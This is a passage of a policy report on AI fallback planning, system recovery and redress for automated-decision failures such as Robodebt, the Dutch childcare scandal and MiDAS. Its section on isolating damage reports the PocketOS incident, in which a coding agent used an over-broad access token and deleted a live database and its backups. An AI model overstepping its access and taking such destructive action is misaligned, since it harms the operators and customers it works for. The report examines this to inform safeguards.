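Suppose that on a normal day 1,700 of the city's 2,000 payments go to households whose circumstances haven't changed since last month. The other 300 involve a new claim or a change, such as a lost job. The table uses invented figures to compare four fallbacks. The cost is what the city pays each year to keep each fallback ready.

| Fallback | Yearly cost | Payments a day | Time to start | Main weakness |
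|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve caseworkers assess claims by hand | $200,000 | 300 | 2 hours | Low capacity, and skills may fade |
| Simple software repeats last month's payments | $50,000 | 1,700 | 4 hours | Cannot assess new or changed claims |
| A second AI supplier takes over | $400,000 | 2,000 | 1 day, if already connected and tested | May fail with the first |
| Reduced service, with emergency cash for families who have none | $20,000 | 500 | 2 hours | Everyone else waits |

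The first two options together can make all 2,000 payments for $250,000 a year, whereas no single option is both cheap and sufficient. The software repeats the unchanged payments, and the caseworkers assess the rest. This can last for months, because once a caseworker sets a new amount, the software repeats it the next month. But there is no spare capacity, so if two caseworkers are ill, 50 claims a day go unassessed. The arrangement also depends on last month's payment file being correct.

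When organisations have no fallback, staff usually improvise a reduced service. In June 2017 the shipping company Maersk lost most of its computers to NotPetya, malware that did not involve AI and that attackers spread through an update to Ukrainian tax software. Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017) describes staff moving goods using WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes. One customer service team set up its own way of taking bookings and accepted more than 30,000, according to Fraud Conference News' *Implementing the Lessons Learned From Maersk's Major Cyberattack*. Maersk's chairman said volume fell by only 20% during ten days essentially without IT, CIO Dive reports.

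Maersk's staff could improvise because they knew how to ship a container. An office where AI has assessed every claim for five years may no longer have anyone who knows how to assess one. Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* reports that port authorities also helped Maersk by letting it move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the paperwork later. The benefit office could seek a similar agreement with its auditors in advance, so that staff can pay claims first and complete the files afterwards.

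According to Adam Banks, who ran Maersk's technology at the time, the company had kept its plan for continuing business and its plan for restoring computers in one document, and nobody had considered what to do with no technology at all. Maersk now separates them, and the people who write the plan for continuing business have to assume that no IT works. For a city that relies on AI, the equivalent is a plan for paying households when the AI, the login system and the network are all down.

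### Why a second supplier may fail with the first

A second AI supplier is the only option in the table that replaces the whole service, but its value depends on the two suppliers failing at different times. If each is down on 2% of days and their failures are independent, both are down on 0.04% of days, or about one day in seven years. If a fifth of each supplier's outages come from a shared cause, both are down on about 0.43% of days, more than ten times as often.

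A shared model or cloud provider is one such cause. Bad data is another, since incorrect income figures from the tax authority would cause errors in both systems. The second supplier may also lack the computing capacity to take on all the first supplier's forty cities at once.

Even systems with no parts in common can make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million test inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance, and on some inputs eight failed at once. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and co-authors, found a similar pattern in language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A second supplier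 therefore protects better against an outage than against wrong decisions, and a claim may be valid even if two AI systems reject it.

Governments can also withdraw a working model. On Friday, 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to a company statement quoted by Willison, and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that access returned the next day.

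The interruption lasted 19 days, and customers' engineers could not have shortened it. A city that had promised to restore its service within 24 hours would have had to switch to something else. Switching may have been fairly easy, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and few customers had probably relied on such new models for long. A customer would still have needed to test an older model on its own work beforehand. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in how the United States uses export controls. A second American supplier would not protect a European city against an order that covered both companies, but simple software on the city's own computers would.

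### Whether people can still do the work

Manual work avoids most of these shared failures, but only if people can still do it well. The evidence that has attracted the most attention comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for growths. Quality is easy to measure there with the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

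*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen, but they used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without the tool after its introduction with those from the three months before. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The association remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex.

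The study's design does not rule out other explanations for the decline. The number of examinations rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the heavier workload may have caused the decline. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those starting rates had been unusually high by chance. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so it is unclear how much the decline would harm patients.

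If AI did cause the drop, lack of practice is very unlikely to be the reason, because the doctors performed hundreds of examinations without AI during those three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people used to AI advice become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. That would be a problem for any fallback that relies on occasional practice.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

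| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. This trial followed the same doctors for longer than the Polish study, but it is also small, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, so the two results are compatible. The Norwegian doctors knew the AI was gone, while the Polish doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others, which may be closer to a sudden outage.

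AI might even improve some people's skills. In a study of only six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. So it is too early to say that AI generally erodes skills. None of these studies covers staff who haven't done a task for years or new staff who never learned it, which are the cases a city has most reason to fear.

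### How airlines and hospitals stay in practice

Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and co-authors put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments fairly well, even though they seldom practised these skills. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

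A benefit office caseworker who returns to manual work may still fill in the forms correctly but have forgotten how to spot an inconsistent claim. Practice should therefore include difficult claims.

American airline pilots need at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to keep flying passengers. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, and since 2019 its rules have required simulator training in tasks such as flying by hand when airspeed readings are unreliable. Airlines thus combine a little regular practice on real flights with simulator training for emergencies too dangerous to rehearse in the air.

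Hospitals prepare mainly for the loss of electronic patient records. American federal safety guides advise them to keep paper forms on the wards and a read-only copy of the records, and to hold an unannounced drill at least once a year. *Implications of Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2018), by Ethan Larsen and co-authors, examined 76 safety reports from periods when the records were unavailable. In nearly half, staff had not followed the downtime procedure or the hospital did not have one. Safety reports overrepresent outages that went badly, but drills should reveal failures like these.

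The benefit office needs both a backup way of working, such as paper forms, and staff who keep their skills, as pilots do by flying by hand. Its twelve caseworkers could spend one day a week assessing 300 real claims without seeing the AI's answers, and supervisors would then compare the two sets of decisions. The comparison would show whether the caseworkers are still accurate, which the Polish study suggests a manager should measure rather than assume. It would also give the city a regular check on the AI.

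### Isolating the damage

Restoration starts with isolating the systems that still work from the fault or the intruder. There may be very little time to do this by hand. According to Computer Weekly, NotPetya infected 55,000 of Maersk's computers and 7,000 servers within seven minutes. Maersk ordered a shutdown of its whole network, but Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* reports that the shutdown took six to eight hours.

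Most of the isolation therefore has to be in place before anything goes wrong. NotPetya spread so far partly because it stole the credentials of an administrator with access to the whole network. If Maersk had granted such access only for limited periods, Banks guessed, the malware would have hit 400 to 500 machines. Maersk later installed software that automatically disconnects suspicious devices. When a related attack then reached an employee in Russia, it affected only his computer.

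Excessive access also explains the best-known case of an AI agent destroying a company's data. The company was PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the incident to 24 April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a credentials problem. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent then used an access token that was meant for a limited function but gave it broad powers over the company's systems at Railway, its cloud provider. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes that a single command deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

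The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The lasting loss may have been smaller, because PC Gamer's *AI deletes entire company database and all backups in 9 seconds* reports that the incident ended happily thanks to Railway. Much of the public account comes from Crane, who blames both suppliers. The "confession" he obtained from the agent is weak evidence, because a language model can give a convincing but inaccurate explanation of its actions. The deletion of the backups is more instructive, since Railway's interface wiped them along with the main database, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. Nobody could have intervened within nine seconds, but a token with narrower permissions or a separately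 protected backup would have limited the damage.

### Finding a trusted state

Once the damage has stopped spreading, engineers need a trusted copy of their systems to rebuild from. Maersk almost had none. It used Microsoft's Active Directory, which controls who can log in and what they can open, and kept copies in many offices. The copies updated one another over the network, so NotPetya could reach them too. Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms* quotes Andy Powell, the company's later security chief: "We thought we had nothing to restart the network with." Other backups had survived, but their index was on an infected server.

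One copy of Active Directory survived because a power cut had disconnected the Lagos office. A local administrator removed the drive and flew with it to Europe, which by Banks's estimate saved up to four weeks. Restoring Active Directory still took nine days, and Powell thought the target should be 24 hours, according to The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*.

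An attacker caused Maersk's loss and an AI agent caused PocketOS's, but at both companies whatever could damage the live data could also damage the backups. In Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*, Powell calls for offline backups and regular checks that they work. Another option is storage that nobody, including an administrator, can erase before a set date. However, an offline copy that staff connect to the network once a week can be seven days out of date when they need it.

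To return a service that uses AI to the trusted state, the engineers need both clean records and a version of the model that worked, with the instructions and access rights it had at the time. If they restore the records but leave the faulty model running, it will corrupt the records again. The city's contract should therefore require the supplier to keep earlier versions of the model available for at least as long as the city keeps its backups.

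### How far back the backups must go

A recovery point objective is the largest amount of recent data, measured in time, that an organisation is willing to lose. If the benefit office backs up its records every night and the database fails in the afternoon, staff lose less than a day's entries, so the office can set an objective of 24 hours. But the office can meet that objective only if someone notices the failure at once.

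Suppose instead that the AI system corrupts records for 21 days before anyone notices. If the city keeps daily backups for 14 days, every copy contains errors. If it keeps them for 30 days, staff can restore the copy from the night before the corruption began, but they then have to re-create 21 days of entries. At 300 new or changed claims a day, that is 6,300 entries.

The general rule is that a city can be sure of having a clean copy only if

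R ≥ d + b

where R is how long it keeps each backup, d is how long the corruption goes unnoticed and b is the time between backups. The data it has to re-create covers a period of between d and d + b. Backing up every hour instead of every day makes b smaller, but the city would still lose three weeks of entries, because almost all of the loss comes from d.

| Backups kept for | Corruption noticed after | Clean copy | Entries to re-create |
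|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 21 days | No | No clean starting point |
| 30 days | 21 days | Yes | 6,300 |
| 14 days | 7 days | Yes | 2,100 |

Earlier detection can therefore be worth more than extra storage. The weekly check of 300 claims would help. If 1% of the AI's decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 63% for a sample of 100. Rarer errors could still go unnoticed for weeks, so the city should also keep some monthly copies for a year.

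Re-creating the entries can also take longer than restoring the database. Twelve caseworkers who each handle 25 claims a day would need 21 working days for 6,300 entries, and they can't do this while they are also the fallback for new claims. If the city kept a separate log of every application as it arrived, and the AI system could not alter that log, software could re-enter the applications and the caseworkers would assess only the difficult ones. Without such a log, the city might have to ask thousands of households to apply again.

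To find the newest clean copy, engineers can take the backup from the middle of the 30 days, restore it on an isolated computer, and compare it with outside evidence, such as bank records and the original forms. They then try a newer backup if that one is clean, or an older one if it isn't. Each test halves the range, so about five are enough. This method works only if the corruption stayed in the records once it began, and each test must check enough records to catch rare errors.

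### Rebuilding in order

In the benefit office, engineers have to restore the login system before the database, the application and the AI. They also have to check it the most strictly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and mitigating Active Directory compromises* explains that whoever controls Active Directory has privileged access to every system and user it manages. An intruder who remained in the login system could therefore get into everything the engineers rebuilt afterwards.

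Microsoft found a way to decrypt Maersk's infected computers, but only one at a time. Banks, who led Maersk's IT team, chose instead to wipe them and install a new, clean build, which he thought saved eight to ten days. About 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joined his team of 2,000, and sales and support staff learned to set up computers so that specialists could do harder work. At one point they ran short of USB sticks. Banks credits Maersk's openness about the attack for much of the outside help.

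Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to its chairman, but Banks says the business took three months to recover fully. The ten-day figure covers most of the reinstallation, so it is the wrong benchmark for a city estimating when every service will be back to normal. Maersk estimated the cost at $200 million to $300 million in 2017, while Infosecurity Magazine later reported $700 million, excluding lost revenue.

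The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, an ordinary software failure, was also slow to repair, even though the company withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed by then. They couldn't stay on long enough to receive a fix, so someone often had to start each one in a special mode and delete a file. Computers with encrypted disks also required a recovery key. CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of its Windows software was running again by 25 July.

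If the city has 600 crashed computers and each takes 15 minutes to repair this way, ten technicians need 15 hours. If they keep the recovery keys on one of the crashed servers, they have to repair that server first. A service can also remain disrupted after its computers work again. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling software could not catch up with where its crews were.

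Electricity returned much faster after the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. AI was not one of these factors. The grid failed at 12:33 p.m., and Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, reported that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 7 a.m. the next day.

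Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators restoring a dead grid begin with stations that can start by themselves, such as some hydroelectric plants. This procedure is called a black start. Each station powers a small area, or island, where operators add customers gradually to keep supply and demand in balance. They then synchronise the islands and join them. In Spain, lines from France and Morocco also supplied power within the first hour. According to Power Peak Digest, Spain had eight islands running by 3:30 p.m., though some of the first attempts failed. Operators had restored the whole transmission system in Portugal by 12:22 a.m. and in Spain by 4 a.m.

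Unlike Maersk, the operators had largely intact equipment, a restoration procedure, and neighbouring grids that could supply power at once. They also had no corrupted records to sort out, because a power line can work today even if yesterday's data was wrong. The blackout is a useful comparison for an AI failure that stops a service, but too optimistic for one that leaves bad data behind. Even a practised procedure can go wrong, and Digital Substation reports that the final investigation called for mandatory black-start tests every three years or after significant changes to key control systems. A city could apply the same rule to AI and retest its restoration plan whenever the supplier changes the model.

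### Checking and reconnecting

Before the rebuilt benefit system makes real payments, staff should run it on old claims whose correct outcome they know, including claims from the kinds of household that the faulty update mishandled. It can then assess new claims while the caseworkers and the simple software continue to make the payments. If its decisions match theirs, the city can let it handle a small share of claims, perhaps 5% on the first day, and increase that share while its results remain accurate.

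Checking can start before everything is rebuilt. According to Deloitte's *UK Impact Report*, a Deloitte team at Maersk checked the security of new servers as others built them, more than 1,200 in ten days. Deloitte was describing its own work, and a server is easier to check against a standard than an AI system's judgement. Still, the benefit office could test the login system and the database while the supplier prepares a corrected model.

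Connections to other organisations should be restored one at a time. If the city reconnects before the housing office and the tax authority have corrected the records they copied, the errors can get back into its clean database. Staff also have to decide when the fallback is no longer needed. The benefit office is busiest at the start of the month, so it should keep its caseworkers available until the rebuilt system has handled the full load at the start of at least one month.

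## Reversing wrong decisions and compensating people

After the benefit system is restored, the people it wronged, such as the tenant who lost her flat, still need redress. That means finding them, cancelling the wrong decisions and compensating them for what they lost. Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan have each had to do this for tens or hundreds of thousands of people after automated decisions went wrong. Australia and the Netherlands were still paying compensation in late 2026.

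### Three failures

From 2015 to 2019 Australia used a scheme called Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of social security. The software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. This works only for people with steady earnings. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost their job would correctly report no income while on benefits. The software would assume they had earned A$500 a fortnight all year, and the government demanded repayment from anyone who could not explain the difference.

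The Dutch tax authority also pays childcare benefit. For years it reclaimed the whole annual amount from parents over small errors and treated many of them as fraudsters. From 2013, officials used a self-learning risk model to help choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model gave higher risk scores to parents without Dutch nationality.

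Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its MiDAS system in October 2013. When a claimant's figures differed from an employer's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer in time, MiDAS could record fraud and impose a penalty of four times the disputed benefit. The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud decisions that MiDAS had made without human involvement and found 93% of them wrong.

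| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | About 433,000 | 43,753 recognised parents by the end of 2025, plus their families | About 40,000 |
| Automation | Fixed arithmetic rule | Learned risk model chose cases; officials decided | Fixed rules, often with no human decision |
| First warnings to suspension | 5 years, from legal advice in late 2014 to November 2019 | At least 2½ years, from an internal memo in March 2017 to a court ruling in October 2019 | A few months from a federal lawsuit in April 2015; almost 2 years from launch |
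| Suspension to payment | Refunds within a year; damages in 2022 and from October 2026 | A few hundred parents within months; most from 2021 onwards | Refunds by 2017; damages settlement approved in 2024 |
| Cost of redress | Over A$2.4 billion | €6.9 billion by the end of 2025; €11.3 billion budgeted | About $41 million |

The number of people affected by Robodebt comes from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* by Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement. The Australian government has also referred to more than 500,000 victims, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Prime Minister of Australia). The Dutch figures come from the government's answers to the lower house of parliament, in *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

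The A$2.4 billion reported by The New Daily (2026) matches the sum of the two settlements and all A$1.76 billion of unlawful debts, but the government had collected only about A$751 million of those debts. The cash cost of refunds and settlements is therefore closer to A$1.4 billion.

Only the Dutch case involved what most people would now call AI, and even there officials and a harsh reading of the law caused much of the harm. The experience of the people affected is still a good guide to AI cases, because a wrong debt does the same harm whether an average or a neural network produced it. Wrong decisions may be harder to find with AI. Staff can list everyone a fixed rule applied to and recalculate each result, but when a learned model only influenced whom an official investigated, nobody can be sure which cases would have ended differently without it.

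All three systems kept running after people had objected. Government lawyers questioned income averaging before Robodebt began, and Beach quotes the later public inquiry's view that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017. Sandra Palmen, now the state secretary in charge of redress, wrote the Dutch memo of March 2017 when she was a legal adviser at the tax authority.

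### From stopping collection to admitting fault

The first step is to stop enforcement, because every further deduction adds to what the city has to repair. Robodebt took money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. In the Netherlands, a pause on debt collection protected recognised parents from creditors for a year, and 242 used an emergency procedure to prevent eviction or seizure of their property.

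Next, the city has to use its own records to identify everyone affected, because complaints are a poor guide to who was harmed. In Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, legal advisers explain that some people could not respond to the debt letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. They are also unlikely to file a claim. Quick screening can also miss victims. The Dutch first test rejected 14,805 parents whom a full assessment later recognised, about a third of all recognised victims.

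Reversal can be quick when the method was unlawful. In 2020 Australia reduced to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, according to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The government did not first check whether each person owed something on a proper calculation. This cost it some money it could have reclaimed, but spared hundreds of thousands of people another investigation.

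The state can then pay compensation in stages. BOinK's *Korte samenvatting 14e voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie (VGR)*, a summary by a Dutch parents' association, describes the order of steps in 2023. Recognised parents received an apology and €30,000, the state cancelled their public debts and arranged payment of their private arrears, and a full assessment followed. Dealing with debts early matters because creditors may otherwise take the compensation. The Dutch scheme paid off private debts for 15,502 parents, at an average of €13,921 each.

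Every organisation that copied the wrong decision also has to correct its records. For a decision by the benefit office, these are the housing office, the tax authority and any collection agency, and the city should ask each of them to confirm the correction. Compensation can also affect people's benefits. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that the payment does not count as income, but that a higher bank balance could affect recipients' benefits. Dutch parents living abroad may lose local benefits in the same way, and the Dutch government considers it unrealistic to negotiate exemptions with each country.

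The city should also admit fault in writing and withdraw any accusation of fraud. Some harm cannot be repaired. Beach notes many documented deaths connected to Robodebt, and the settlement lets people close to those who died claim compensation if they developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

### How much work a review takes

Suppose the benefit system made faulty decisions for two years, and the city has to review 30,000 cases at 20 hours each, or 600,000 hours in total. If a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year, the review would take 375 employees one year, or the city's twelve caseworkers about 31 years.

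Twenty hours per case may be too low. The Dutch redress agency grew from 420 full-time staff in January 2021 to 2,320 in January 2025, then shrank to 1,562 a year later. Averaging the yearly figures gives roughly 8,000 staff-years for almost 70,000 applications, or about 180 hours each. That includes time spent on objections, payments and preparing files, so the assessment itself took less. But a city has to staff those tasks too, and at 180 hours a case it would need 3,375 people for a year.

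Delay creates more work. By the end of 2025, Dutch courts had ordered the agency 17,937 times to decide within a set time, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines. Missed deadlines can lead to penalty payments, but these cannot speed up an agency that lacks the staff. In June 2026, the country's highest administrative court concluded that the payments no longer worked as an incentive.

The better remedy is to review fewer cases by hand. If the city has complete records, software can apply the correct rule to 20,000 straightforward claims. Staff then review the other 10,000, which takes 125 people for a year. Somebody still has to check a sample of the software's results, because these decisions are automated too and could also be wrong.

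### Flat payments or individual assessment

A flat payment saves the cost of assessing each case but may go to people who suffered no loss. Let s be the share of applicants whom the system wronged, A the flat payment and c the cost of reviewing one case. Paying everyone wastes (1 − s) · A per applicant on average, so it is cheaper than reviewing them when

(1 − s) · A < c

If a 20-hour review costs $1,000 and 60% of applicants have a good claim, paying everyone $1,500 without review wastes $600 per applicant on average. That is less than the cost of a review, so the city should skip it. If the payment is $30,000, the average waste is $12,000, and reviewing claims is much cheaper. The formula leaves out the harm of waiting, which strengthens the case for flat payments, and the false claims that payments without review attract, which weaken it.

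Under the latest Robodebt settlement, claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. Those who repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without proving anything further. Most others can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Claimants who want more can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The administrator expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but the individually assessed ones only from mid-2028. The choice suits a group whose losses vary widely, but someone who needs money urgently may accept A$1,750 for a much larger loss.

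In the Netherlands, about 60% of parents recognised as victims received exactly the €30,000 minimum after their full assessment. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. The state secretary disputes this in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The tax authority's records show that it sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied, so they are not enough to establish who was a victim. She refuses to reopen the assessments, partly because parents have been promised that they can keep the money. That seems right for payments already made, but better records would have prevented much of the dispute.

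Parents with larger losses can claim further damages. The original committee would have needed another ten to twenty years to handle these claims, so the government opened faster routes based on standard amounts. According to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, a digital route can produce an offer within a month, but four in five parents choose a foundation that hears their story in person and takes about three months. The foundation settles around 300 claims a month and needs to reach 675 to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027. By October, Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* reported that the government was expected to miss that target.

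A flat payment may not settle the state's liability either. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the Dutch state liable to three children of an affected mother. The children had already received €6,000 to €8,000 each, according to *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an article on the opinionated news site De Dagelijkse Standaard. The court regarded this as a helping hand rather than compensation for their actual losses. It called the family's case exceptional, so other children would have to prove their own claims. On 3 December, members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) questioned the government about the ruling, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag en de uitspraak van de*.

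### Who has to come forward, and who has to prove what

Robodebt allows an unusual comparison between automatic payment and claims, because the same government used both. The 2021 settlement required no registration. For the new one, the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned people that they would receive nothing unless they registered, and only about 34.4% registered. Beach considered this neither impressively high nor troublingly low, since many of those affected struggle with any kind of bureaucracy. That is a fair reading of how people felt about the settlement, but a process that leaves out almost two-thirds of the group is a poor way to reach victims.

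The benefit office already has its claimants' bank details. It can calculate missed payments and interest and send the money without waiting for an application. People should need to apply only for losses the office has no record of, such as a high-interest loan or a lost tenancy.

The burden of proof can be divided the same way. The city should have to show that a disputed decision was correct, because it holds the records and chose the system. A claimant should have to show that further losses are plausible, with more evidence required for larger sums. Even plausibility can be hard to show. One objector to the Robodebt settlement pointed out that people in severe hardship often couldn't afford medical help, so they have no records of the illness they now seek compensation for. In the Dutch individual route, parents have to show that both the amount of their loss and its link to the benefits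 decision are plausible. Requiring proof also raises the administrator's costs. Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, the foundation that hears parents' stories, attributes part of its higher costs to the ministry's demand for documents.

### What has to exist beforehand

A city can do little of this without a log of each decision. The log should hold the data the system used, the version of the model and its rules, the result, any human involvement, the notice sent and the reply received. Dutch officials lacked a complete record of the replies. The city must also keep the log much longer than its backups. In 2028, an assessor could still be examining a Robodebt decision from 2015. The log contains sensitive information, so few people should have access to it, and the city should record each use.

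The files also have to be usable. In 2025 the Dutch agency took an average of 91 days to remove other people's details from a file and hand it over, and in early 2026 it took 45. Contact details need to be up to date too, because the agency still couldn't reach about 200 parents in early 2026 to complete their assessments.

Appeal bodies can detect a faulty method early, but somebody has to act on their rulings. Australian tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the government kept applying it to everyone who had not appealed. The city could make it a rule to suspend a method after three successful appeals on the same ground, until a lawyer has reviewed it.

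Officials also need legal power to cancel a whole class of decisions, make interim payments and halt collection without an application from each person. The Netherlands passed a special law for its redress operation in 2022, when many families had already waited years. A general law passed in advance would save that time. It should allow only changes in the claimant's favour, because a government could otherwise use the same power to impose new debts in bulk.

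### Liability as a route to compensation

Compensation can also come through the courts. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had caused harm through AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The European Union does have a revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, or presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

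The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it would help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system much more than a tenant whose benefit came late. The tenant's claim would depend mainly on national law, though she might also use the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects and allows compensation for harm caused by violations of the law. American law varies by state, and courts are still deciding when software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed.

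The state was liable, or at least the main target of claims, in Robodebt, the Dutch scandal and MiDAS. Suing a state can require special grounds. Michigan's Supreme Court decided only in 2022 that MiDAS victims could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and a $20 million settlement followed. In Australia, the strongest new claim over Robodebt required proof that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The claimants lacked the documents to prove this when they settled for A$112 million in 2021. A public inquiry then released thousands of documents, and the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more.

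About a fifth of that new money could go to lawyers, administrators and the company that financed the lawsuit. Liability can make a careless developer or government pay, but a household that needs rent this month cannot wait for it. The city should pay first, from insurance or public funds if necessary, and its contract with the supplier should let it recover the money afterward.

### Whether apology and compensation restore trust

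The policy paper *Accountability and justice* claims that Robodebt made many people less willing to trust and engage with government services. It is much less clear whether redress reverses such an effect, because the best experiments on apology and compensation involve businesses or laboratory tasks.

Two studies of apologies and compensation reached conflicting results. In *The Power of Apology* (2010), Johannes Abeler and co-authors studied eBay customers who had left a poor rating. After an apology, 45% withdrew the rating, compared with 23% of those who were offered money. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (2022), by Basil Halperin and co-authors, followed about 1.5 million Uber passengers after late trips and found nearly the opposite. An apology alone did little for later spending, a $5 coupon raised it, and repeated apologies could backfire. Both studies are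 also weak evidence about trust in a state that has wrongly accused someone of fraud, because they measured only how customers responded to poor service.

The reason for the failure may matter more. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim et al., 2004) found that an apology restored trust better than a denial when people blamed a lack of competence, but less well when they blamed a lack of integrity. If the same holds for governments, a city can apologise more effectively for a software fault than for ignoring its lawyers for three years. Denying that it ignored them would not solve the problem, because an inquiry can later publish the documents, as the one in Australia did.

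Dutch surveys measure satisfaction with redress, which is related to trust but not the same. Parents gave the full assessment an average of 7.1 out of 10. Among parents who had filed an objection, 41% gave the procedure a failing mark, and 47% felt that the final decision did justice to their situation. The parents who objected were dissatisfied from the start, so the gap does not show that the objection procedure reduced satisfaction. The slower, personal route may be popular because parents want someone to hear them, but some may have chosen it because they expected more money, since its settlements averaged more than €76,000.

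The benefit office could measure trust by checking whether households that received redress apply for new benefits as often as similar households the failure did not affect. If they do, they are at least willing to deal with the city again.

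## Financing losses and replacing lost income

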